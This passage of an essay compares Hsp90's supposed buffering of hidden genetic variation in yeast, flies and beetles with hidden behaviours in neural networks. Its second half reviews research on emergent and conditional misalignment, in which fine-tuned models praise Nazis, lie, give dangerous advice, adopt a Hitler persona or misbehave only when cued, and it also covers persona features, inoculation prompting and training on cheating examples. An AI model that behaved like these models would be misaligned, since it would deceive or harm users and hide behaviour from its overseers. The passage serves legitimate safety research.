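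A drug can have side effects, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with radicicol, which blocks Hsp90 but has an unrelated chemical structure. The lines responded to the two drugs in nearly the same way, with a typical correlation of 0.95. Shortening the growth time produced less similar changes, with a typical correlation of 0.76. Blocking Hsp90 therefore explains the results better than slower growth does.

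Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also repeated the experiment on four collections of strains that had lived under selection. This time, blocking Hsp90 tended to increase the variation between strains, as earlier studies suggested it would. These strains differed genetically far more than the accumulation lines did, but their cells did not vary much more in shape under ordinary conditions. Selection had evidently removed many of the strains with unusual cells.

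The ancestor of the 94 lines might have responded unusually to the drug. To check this, the researchers examined 78 offspring of a cross between two very different strains. Each allele in these offspring had survived selection in at least one parent's lineage, but selection had not acted on the new combinations of alleles.

Suppose one parent has effects of $+1$ and $-1$ at two genes, and the other has $-1$ and $+1$. Both parents have a total of 0, but some of their offspring have a total of $+2$ or $-2$. Crossing the parents therefore partly reverses the effect of selection on these combinations. Blocking Hsp90 tended to reduce variation among the 78 offspring from the experimental cross, as it had among the accumulation lines.

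| Collection | Strains | Had selection sorted the genotypes? | Variation between strains when the drug blocked Hsp90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated new mutations | 94 | Hardly at all | Tended to fall |
| Offspring of a cross | 78 | The alleles, but not the new combinations | Tended to fall |
| Strains used to make ale | 36 | Yes | Tended to rise |
| Strains from around the world | 24 | Yes | Tended to rise |
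| A related wild species from English soil | 18 | Yes | Tended to rise |
| The same wild strains with one set of chromosomes | 18 | Yes | Tended to rise |

These results are for yeast cell shape at one mild dose, so they don't rule out general buffering of fly wings or eyes. They are still strong evidence against the usual inference. With the same measurements and statistical methods, the same drug released variation in the naturally selected strains and slightly reduced it in the others, so the choice of traits can't explain the difference.

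### Lines that cross and lines that spread

In every collection, the drug changed the order of the strains much more than the spread between them. A strain with unusually large bud angles might have ordinary ones with the drug, while another strain moved in the opposite direction. Let $d$ be the change in a strain's trait when the researchers add the drug. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations among strains without and with the drug, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of values, then

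$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 + 2\sigma_1\sigma_2(1-r)$$

On a graph with one line joining each strain's two values, the first term is large if the lines spread apart or move closer together, and the second is large if they cross. General buffering would appear as spreading, because all the hidden differences would grow at once.

Selection can turn crossing into spreading. In the example with $z$ and $z'$, both standard deviations are 1 before selection and the correlation is 0, so the variance of $d$ is 2 and all of it comes from crossing. After selection, the standard deviations are 0.28 and 1. Spreading now contributes 0.51 of the variance of $d$, which is now 1.08, or nearly half, although the disturbance still affects each genotype as it did before. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues propose this explanation for yeast. Spreading was only a small part of Hsp90's effect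 in every collection they studied, but it was smallest in the accumulation lines and the offspring of the cross.

Hsp90 still buffers the alleles whose effects appear when it fails, in the sense that it normally makes those effects smaller. For example, some FANCA proteins work only while Hsp90 binds them. But these cases don't show that Hsp90 makes most mutations less harmful. For premise 2, this means a natural population can carry many alleles that Hsp90 hides, even though Hsp90 doesn't protect against mutations in general.

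The difference matters for cancer treatment. Tumours mutate quickly, so some researchers hoped that cancer cells depended on Hsp90 to mask their mutations and that blocking it would expose the damage. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues think their results undermine this hope. They are more interested in combining a low dose of an Hsp90 blocker with another cancer drug. Some mutations need Hsp90 to make a tumour resistant, and a low dose may be enough to prevent resistance from evolving. They describe early results in one type of breast cancer as promising, but expect any general tendency towards potentiation to contribute little, because rank changes were much more common.

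### Finding an actual suppressor

Sometimes a mechanism does hide the variation, and an experimenter can show this by finding and removing it. *Transcriptional Derepression Uncovers Cryptic Higher-Order Genetic Interactions* (2015) describes such a case in yeast. A mutation had exposed certain combinations of hidden variants. The researchers found evidence that these variants could have an effect only if one or more other genes were active, and that the cell normally silenced those genes. When they deleted the repressor that silenced them, they exposed a similar set of variants.

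This goes well beyond observing a release, because the researchers predicted which variants would appear if they removed a particular component. It still doesn't show that the repressor reduces the effects of mutations in general. To show that, they would have to test it on new mutations, as with *HTZ1* and Hsp90.

### Behaviour that training never scored

In a network, training takes the place of selection. It adjusts behaviour on the training inputs, and the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with any others. Behaviour on those other inputs can still change, because all inputs use many of the same weights, but nothing ensures that it improves.

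Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be polite using only English questions, and the model then answers a Welsh question rudely. Fine-tuning may have built a circuit that blocks rudeness but doesn't activate on Welsh. Or it may have changed only how the model answers English questions, in which case the model still answers Welsh ones as it did before fine-tuning, and the Welsh question has not disabled anything.

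A network with two weights illustrates the second case. Suppose $w_1$ sets how rude its answers are to English questions, $w_2$ does the same for Welsh ones, and both equal 3 after pretraining. Fine-tuning on English alone reduces $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 3. A tester who has tried only English will be surprised by the rude answers to Welsh questions, but the network has no gate or other part that suppresses rudeness.

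D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the broader problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. They trained image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs but differed much more on degraded ones. Ordinary photographs correspond to the normal conditions in the example with $z$ and $z'$. Later experiments, such as those of Kwok and colleagues, have shown that even a very small disturbance early in training can produce such differences.

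Damaging a model and watching for bad behaviour can also mislead, because safety training makes unwanted behaviours rare, and a rare behaviour has more room to become common than to become rarer. Suppose a behaviour has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and some damage is equally likely to raise or lower $s$ by 2. If $p$ starts at 0.001, it becomes either 0.0073 or 0.0001. The average is 0.0037, nearly four times the original rate. If $p$ starts at 0.5, the average stays at 0.5.

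The damage in this example makes rare behaviours more common on average, whether or not they are bad. A researcher who recorded only unwanted behaviours could therefore mistake almost any part of the network for a suppressor. It would be better to also record equally rare behaviours that nobody had trained the model to avoid. If these increased just as much, the damaged part would probably not be a specific suppressor of bad behaviour.

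### A control experiment for networks

An experiment with a harmless behaviour, such as answering in rhyme, could distinguish suppression from a lack of constraint. A researcher would pretrain three small models on the same mixture of English and Welsh, varying only whether the answers rhyme. Answers would rhyme in both languages for the first model, only in Welsh for the second, and in neither language for the third. The researcher would then fine-tune all three on English questions with plain prose answers until none of them rhymed in English.

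The first two models would probably both rhyme if asked a question in Welsh, so that test can't distinguish them. A more informative test keeps the questions in English and disturbs the weights, for example by adding random numbers or training briefly on unrelated text. If fine-tuning gave the first model a suppressor, the disturbance should sometimes disable it and bring back English rhymes. The second model can also rhyme, but it never learned to do so in English, so it has no suppressed English rhyming to bring back.

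| Test | Model that once rhymed in both languages | Model that rhymed only in Welsh | Model that never rhymed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh question, weights intact | Rhyme | Rhyme | Prose |
| English question, weights disturbed, if fine-tuning built a suppressor | Rhyme fairly often | Rhyme seldom | Rhyme hardly ever |
| English question, weights disturbed, if fine-tuning overwrote the habit | Rhyme seldom | Rhyme seldom | Rhyme hardly ever |

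The second model is needed because damage might make a model confuse English with Welsh, which could produce a few English rhymes without any suppressor. Both of the first two models should be prone to this, so only clearly more English rhymes from the first model than from the second would point to suppression. The researcher would also have to try disturbances of several sizes and repeat the experiment with several random seeds, since one trio of models might differ by chance.

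Another experiment would test whether a suspected component $X$ is a general buffer like the one Hsp90 was supposed to be. It copies the paired design that Richardson and colleagues used and requires no new training. The researcher makes several hundred random changes $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$, applies the same changes to the weights $\theta_X$ of a copy in which $X$ is disabled, and compares

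$$\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon\big[f(\theta+\epsilon)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \operatorname{Var}_\epsilon\big[f(\theta_X+\epsilon)\big]$$

for many features $f$ of the output. If $X$ is a general buffer, the second variance should be larger for most of them. If it is larger for some and smaller for about as many others, $X$ only interacts with the changes, as *HTZ1* does with mutations. Measuring logits instead of probabilities would avoid the bias that affects rare behaviours. The researcher should choose the features before looking at the results, and include behaviours that no developer has tried to remove.

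Researchers have already done important parts of the first experiment. O'Brien and colleagues came closest, because their filtered models served as a control for the circuit-broken ones. The team also asked the models the same questions before and after the training on Wikipedia, so unfamiliar input can't explain why the circuit-broken models recovered. But circuit breaking is a special kind of training, and ordinary fine-tuning may work differently.

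The other experiments are less conclusive. Lee, Foote and colleagues measured fast relearning of Korean, which could occur whether or not anything was blocking what remained of the language. Lee, Bai and colleagues did not compare their model with one that had never learned to be abusive. The work on copied names gives direct evidence of suppression, but not of suppression produced by fine-tuning.

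None of these four studies includes a comparison model that can produce the behaviour but was never trained against it, like the model that rhymes only in Welsh. That comparison is most needed when unusual prompts cause the failure, because a prompt can elicit the same bad answer from a model whose suppressor has failed and from one that never had a suppressor.

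## Which behaviours appear after a perturbation, and whether they stay

Premises 4 and 5 lead to predictions that researchers can test without finding a suppressor. If networks resemble flies with impaired Hsp90, one disturbance should bring out many unrelated behaviours, and each network's background should determine which ones appear. Almost any strong disturbance should have this effect. A behaviour that training rewards under unusual conditions should eventually appear under ordinary ones.

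### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security weakness that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects.

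*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code had this effect only when the request gave no legitimate reason for it.

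Most answers were still acceptable, and the rate of misaligned ones depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or five other subjects also made them broadly misaligned. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment.

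One disturbance can therefore bring out many behaviours, as premise 4 predicts. But the disturbance here is training that rewards bad behaviour, whereas a heat shock doesn't reward a deformed wing. The behaviours may have appeared because training strengthened something, not because it disabled a suppressor.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training help separate these explanations. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice, and then about as strongly as the safety-trained version. If only safety training had been holding back broad misbehaviour, this model should have shown it before fine-tuning. Its training as a helpful assistant might still have suppressed it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, models without safety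 training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones, so safety training may have given some protection there.

### Shared features and scattered deformities

Wang and colleagues examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one while the model was answering. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm or fiction.

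They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the insecure examples, but it also leads the model to give bad advice on other subjects. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He said that a character who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would be rare in pretraining text, so a generally bad character is easier to fit. He added that nobody has a full explanation.

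A small formula shows how one feature can affect many behaviours. Let behaviour $i$ have probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, where

$$s_i = b_i + a_i f$$

Here $f$ is the strength of the shared feature, and $a_i$ is its effect on behaviour $i$. If $b_i = -5$ and $a_i = 1$ for ten behaviours, raising $f$ from 0 to 3 increases the probability of each from 0.7% to 12%. All ten become more common together, although nothing was blocking them.

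Nadaf tested a version of this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and identified the directions in which its internal activity differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the identified directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than the change of character.

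Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four other models and traced them to pretraining documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning strengthened these features and weakened others related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so it may also have removed some suppression.

A single evil character is still too simple an explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different material. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.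 In the model Olmo, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

The flies' deformities have much less in common than a misaligned model's answers do. Low Hsp90 gave some flies deformed legs and others deformed eyes, and these defects do not form a coordinated alternative kind of fly. The model's answers often sound as though they came from the same sort of person, which more closely resembles plasticity, as in the castes of social insects. Premise 4's prediction therefore holds, but mostly because training strengthens a few features that influence many behaviours, rather than because it disables a buffer that had kept those behaviours hidden.

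### How much depends on the model?

In Rutherford and Lindquist's experiments, different strains of flies developed different deformities after the same disturbance. The equivalent test for networks is to give several base models the same fine-tuning and compare the behaviours that appear.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested the resulting models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and toxic language, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. A single score would have hidden these differences, just as a count of abnormal flies would not distinguish deformed legs from deformed eyes.

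The rate of one behaviour in model $m$ after training on dataset $d$ can be written as

$$y_{md} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{md} + \varepsilon_{md}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, $\beta_d$ is the effect of the dataset, $\gamma_{md}$ is that model's particular response to that dataset, and $\varepsilon_{md}$ is chance variation between training runs. The biological prediction concerns $\alpha_m$ and $\gamma_{md}$. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their experiment can't separate $\gamma_{md}$ from $\varepsilon_{md}$.

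Chance variation between training runs can be large. Dubiński and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the same data with different random seeds. The data included 90 harmless questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered them; one answer, for example, named Wagner as his favourite composer. Under one test prompt, the models gave their name as Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

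Some differences between models look systematic. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching, then worded the test questions like those requests, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven runs. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%. In Nadaf's smaller model, training on the teaching version led to more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than training on ordinary insecure code (1.8–5.2%), the reverse of the usual order.

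The effect of model size is less clear. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights and found rates of up to 40% in models with 14 billion. Evans told Qureshi that larger models do not seem to avoid emergent misalignment, but researchers don't yet understand how it changes with size.

The training data also help determine which behaviours appear. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Yet different fine-tuned models can rely on some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads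 by their contribution to misalignment and finds that three of the top five locations recur in every fine-tuned model it compares.

The behaviours that appear after fine-tuning therefore depend partly on the model's state beforehand, but also on the examples of particular behaviour in the fine-tuning data. A fly's response to heat depends more on its background, because heat contains no information about how to build a deformed leg and the fly's own genes must supply it.

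### General stress and specific cues

Heat, geldanamycin and a mutation in the Hsp90 gene can all expose hidden differences in flies. Several equally unspecific disturbances have had little effect on models. When Nadaf added a random direction to his model's internal activity, at the same strength as the persona directions, misalignment did not increase. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on the requests from the harmful datasets, paired with acceptable answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment.

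The closest analogue to general stress is a side experiment by Wang and colleagues. After only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers. Crudely disrupting the model's usual behaviour may have been enough to bring out these answers, but the effect was mild.

Li and colleagues tested whether misalignment depends on how similar a prompt is to the harmful training data. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and measured how far the base model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average received more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such trend, which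 is one reason they doubt that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character.

If unfamiliarity alone brought out bad behaviour, we would expect the opposite result. However, a prompt can be far from the harmful data and still be ordinary, so this does not test extremely strange inputs. The scores also came from another language model, whose ratings agreed only moderately with human ones.

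Dubiński and colleagues show more clearly how specific the conditions can be. They call misbehaviour conditional misalignment if it appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, always in a fish dish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

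| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Request to format the answer as Python text | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Question worded as a request for teaching material | Near zero | 7.1% |

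The third result is much weaker than the first two. The 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), so ordinary chat training also removed most of the conditional misbehaviour.

A cue in the prompt can trigger misaligned answers without disabling anything in the model. Suppose the probability of a misaligned answer increases with $s = u + cx$, where $x=1$ when the prompt contains the cue and $x=0$ otherwise. Training on harmful examples with the cue raises $u+c$, while training on acceptable examples without it lowers $u$. The easiest way to fit both sets of examples is to make $c$ large. The model then misbehaves when the cue appears because it was trained to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

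A fly breeder could do something similar by selecting for crossveinless wings under heat and against them at ordinary temperatures. Heat would then reliably trigger crossveinless wings because of this selection rather than because it damaged a buffer.

The prediction that general stress should suffice therefore mostly fails, so developers who look for hidden behaviour by trying many strange inputs may miss it. A short question about fishing can reveal behaviour that a long, bizarre prompt doesn't, but a developer who doesn't know about the poisonous recipes has no particular reason to ask it.

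### Beetles that kept their small eyes

A recent study of the red flour beetle supports the prediction that released traits can persist. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Kurtz and colleagues reduced Hsp90 production in male pupae of a wild population from Croatia, then mated the adults with untreated females. Many of the offspring had malformed legs, but these defects were not inherited. In the next generation, 32 of 757 beetles had small eyes, a trait nobody had seen before in this population. All 32 came from two of the 15 families.

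A drug that blocks Hsp90 produced small-eyed beetles in three separate experiments. Their eyes had about 75% fewer of the small units that make up an insect's eye. The researchers mated these beetles with one another and established lines in which nearly every beetle had small eyes despite normal Hsp90 production.

Small eyes were also an advantage under constant light, where small-eyed pairs produced 24.3 offspring on average, compared with 18.3 for normal-eyed pairs from the same families. Under a normal cycle of light and dark, the two kinds did equally well. Deformed-eye flies had shown no comparable benefit, so this is better evidence that a released trait can be adaptive.

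Sequencing traced the trait to a region near *atonal*, a gene needed for eye development. Reducing *atonal* activity in normal beetles produced the same small eyes, and reducing Hsp90 lowered *atonal* activity by about 70%. When the researchers crossed lines from the two treatments, all the offspring had small eyes, which suggests that both lines carried the same allele. New transposon insertions would be unlikely to produce the same allele in both lines.

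It is less clear what had hidden the allele. It appears to be mainly recessive, so beetles with one copy usually have normal eyes. Crosses with wild beetles produced small-eyed grandchildren at close to the expected rate of one in four, even though Hsp90 was working normally. Normal Hsp90 therefore doesn't reliably hide the trait in beetles with two copies. The allele might have been hidden partly because it was rare, so few beetles inherited two copies.

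Sayed and colleagues suspect that a change in chromatin is also involved. Drugs that alter chromatin restored normal eyes in up to a third of the offspring of small-eyed beetles. If they are right, impairing Hsp90 could have changed how the allele worked in later generations.

The trait persisted, as premise 5 predicts, but one main genetic difference seems to have been enough. The researchers did not need to bring many alleles together over generations, the way Waddington did with his flies.

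### How long emergent misalignment lasts

Emergent misalignment persists until someone trains or edits the model again, and then it can disappear quickly. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on correct answers, its misalignment score fell within 35 steps to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with good health advice.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that such a recovery can be misleading. A few acceptable examples at first appeared to erase the misalignment, but largely because the two sets of training answers differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again, although superficial features of the data affected how quickly the models changed.

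Waddington could not select against the crossveinless trait once he had fixed it, because a nearly uniform line has little genetic variation to select from. Gradient descent doesn't need variation in a population, so a behaviour that has spread to ordinary inputs can still be easy to reverse.

### Training under a prompt that asks for the trait

Premise 5 also predicts that a behaviour rewarded only under special conditions should spread beyond them, but inoculation prompting appears to do the reverse. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) tested whether a model would learn the other traits in its training examples without keeping an unwanted one. It put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before every training example, then removed the instruction before testing.

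Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example came with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

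Tan and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, on examples of cheating to obtain a high score, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the insecure code had no such effect.

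Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general character. The formula used for conditional misalignment illustrates this, where $u$ is the general tendency to show a trait and $c$ is the extra tendency when a prompt is present. If every training example shows the trait, the gradient on $s$ is proportional to $1-p$, the model's probability of not showing it.

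Suppose $u$ starts at $-5$, so the trait appears 0.7% of the time without a prompt, and training continues until $s=5$. When a prompt is present, $u$ and $c$ each undergo half of the change needed.

| Prompt during training | Initial $s$ under that prompt | Final $u$ | Trait afterwards without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Irrelevant instruction | −5 | 0 | 50% |
| Instruction that asks for the trait | 3 | −4 | 1.8% |

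In the last row, $c$ starts at 8 because the model can already follow the instruction. Training needs to raise $s$ by only 2, and only half of that increase goes to the general tendency $u$. Training under the instruction still makes the trait slightly more common than before, but far less common than training without the instruction would.

The instruction can also be too strong. If $c$ starts at 12, $s$ starts at 7, so training towards 5 lowers $u$ to −6 and makes the trait rarer than it was before training. Wichers and colleagues report cases like this in a second 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, where some instructions produced more of a trait than the training examples contained, and training then reduced that trait under neutral prompts. In another test, the training answers were both playful and brief, and asking for brevity during training made the model playful but hardly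 any briefer.

### Why heat made a trait spread and a prompt contained it

Waddington's heat shock made the crossveinless trait visible in about a third of his flies, so choosing those flies as parents strongly favoured the alleles behind it. Under the threshold model, they averaged about 1.1 standard deviations above the population mean on the underlying factor. If heat had made 99% of flies crossveinless, the chosen parents would have averaged only about 0.03 standard deviations above the mean, and selection would have changed the next generation very little. Similarly, training changes little when an instruction already produces the desired answer.

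The two experiments also had different starting points. Without heat, no flies in the original population were crossveinless, so Waddington needed heat to produce the trait before he could select for it. Tan and colleagues could train the model on written examples of the unwanted trait, even if it would almost never have produced them itself, and their instruction made some of that training unnecessary.

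The two processes are fairly similar in their early stages. After sixteen generations of selection, most heated flies were crossveinless but hardly any unheated ones were. Waddington then bred from the few unheated flies that had the trait, which made it common without heat. An inoculated model may likewise show a trait often with the instruction and rarely without it. Training the model on its rare uninstructed examples would probably make the trait common without the instruction too.

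Reinforcement learning may come closer to Waddington's experiment, because a behaviour has to appear before it can earn a reward. An instruction that makes a rare behaviour common so lets rewards strengthen it much faster. Some of that strengthening could affect how the model behaves without the instruction, so the instruction might make the behaviour spread instead of containing it. Researchers could test this by rewarding a rare, harmless behaviour under instructions of different strengths, then measuring how often it appears without any instruction.

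Existing evidence from reinforcement learning does not show whether an instruction can make a rare behaviour appear. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a realistic training setting with instructions that made cheating acceptable, but Anthropic's researchers had already given those models knowledge of ways to cheat.

### What inoculation leaves behind

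An inoculated model can often still show the trait under the right prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could elicit broad misalignment from an inoculated model trained on insecure code. They also found that small changes in wording mattered, as training instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that only mentioned being evil. When they inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also learned to write in capital letters less strongly.

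Dubiński and colleagues found that the cues that bring a behaviour back could be hard to predict. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, then tested it without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). In nine of ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler much less often than the 31% seen after training without the instruction. When they restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back in some models.

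These models closely fit the definition of hidden behaviour, because they usually pass a test without the cue but readily show the behaviour when the cue returns. Inoculation can therefore create the kind of risk that the canalization analogy describes, although the cue is a request for the behaviour, or resembles one, and does not overload a buffer.

Some training choices make misaligned answers less common. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that instructed it to do so. When the test prompts included the same instruction, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The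 rate also fell, to 6.3%, in a version with the reasoning removed, so part of the improvement may have come from the format of the answers.
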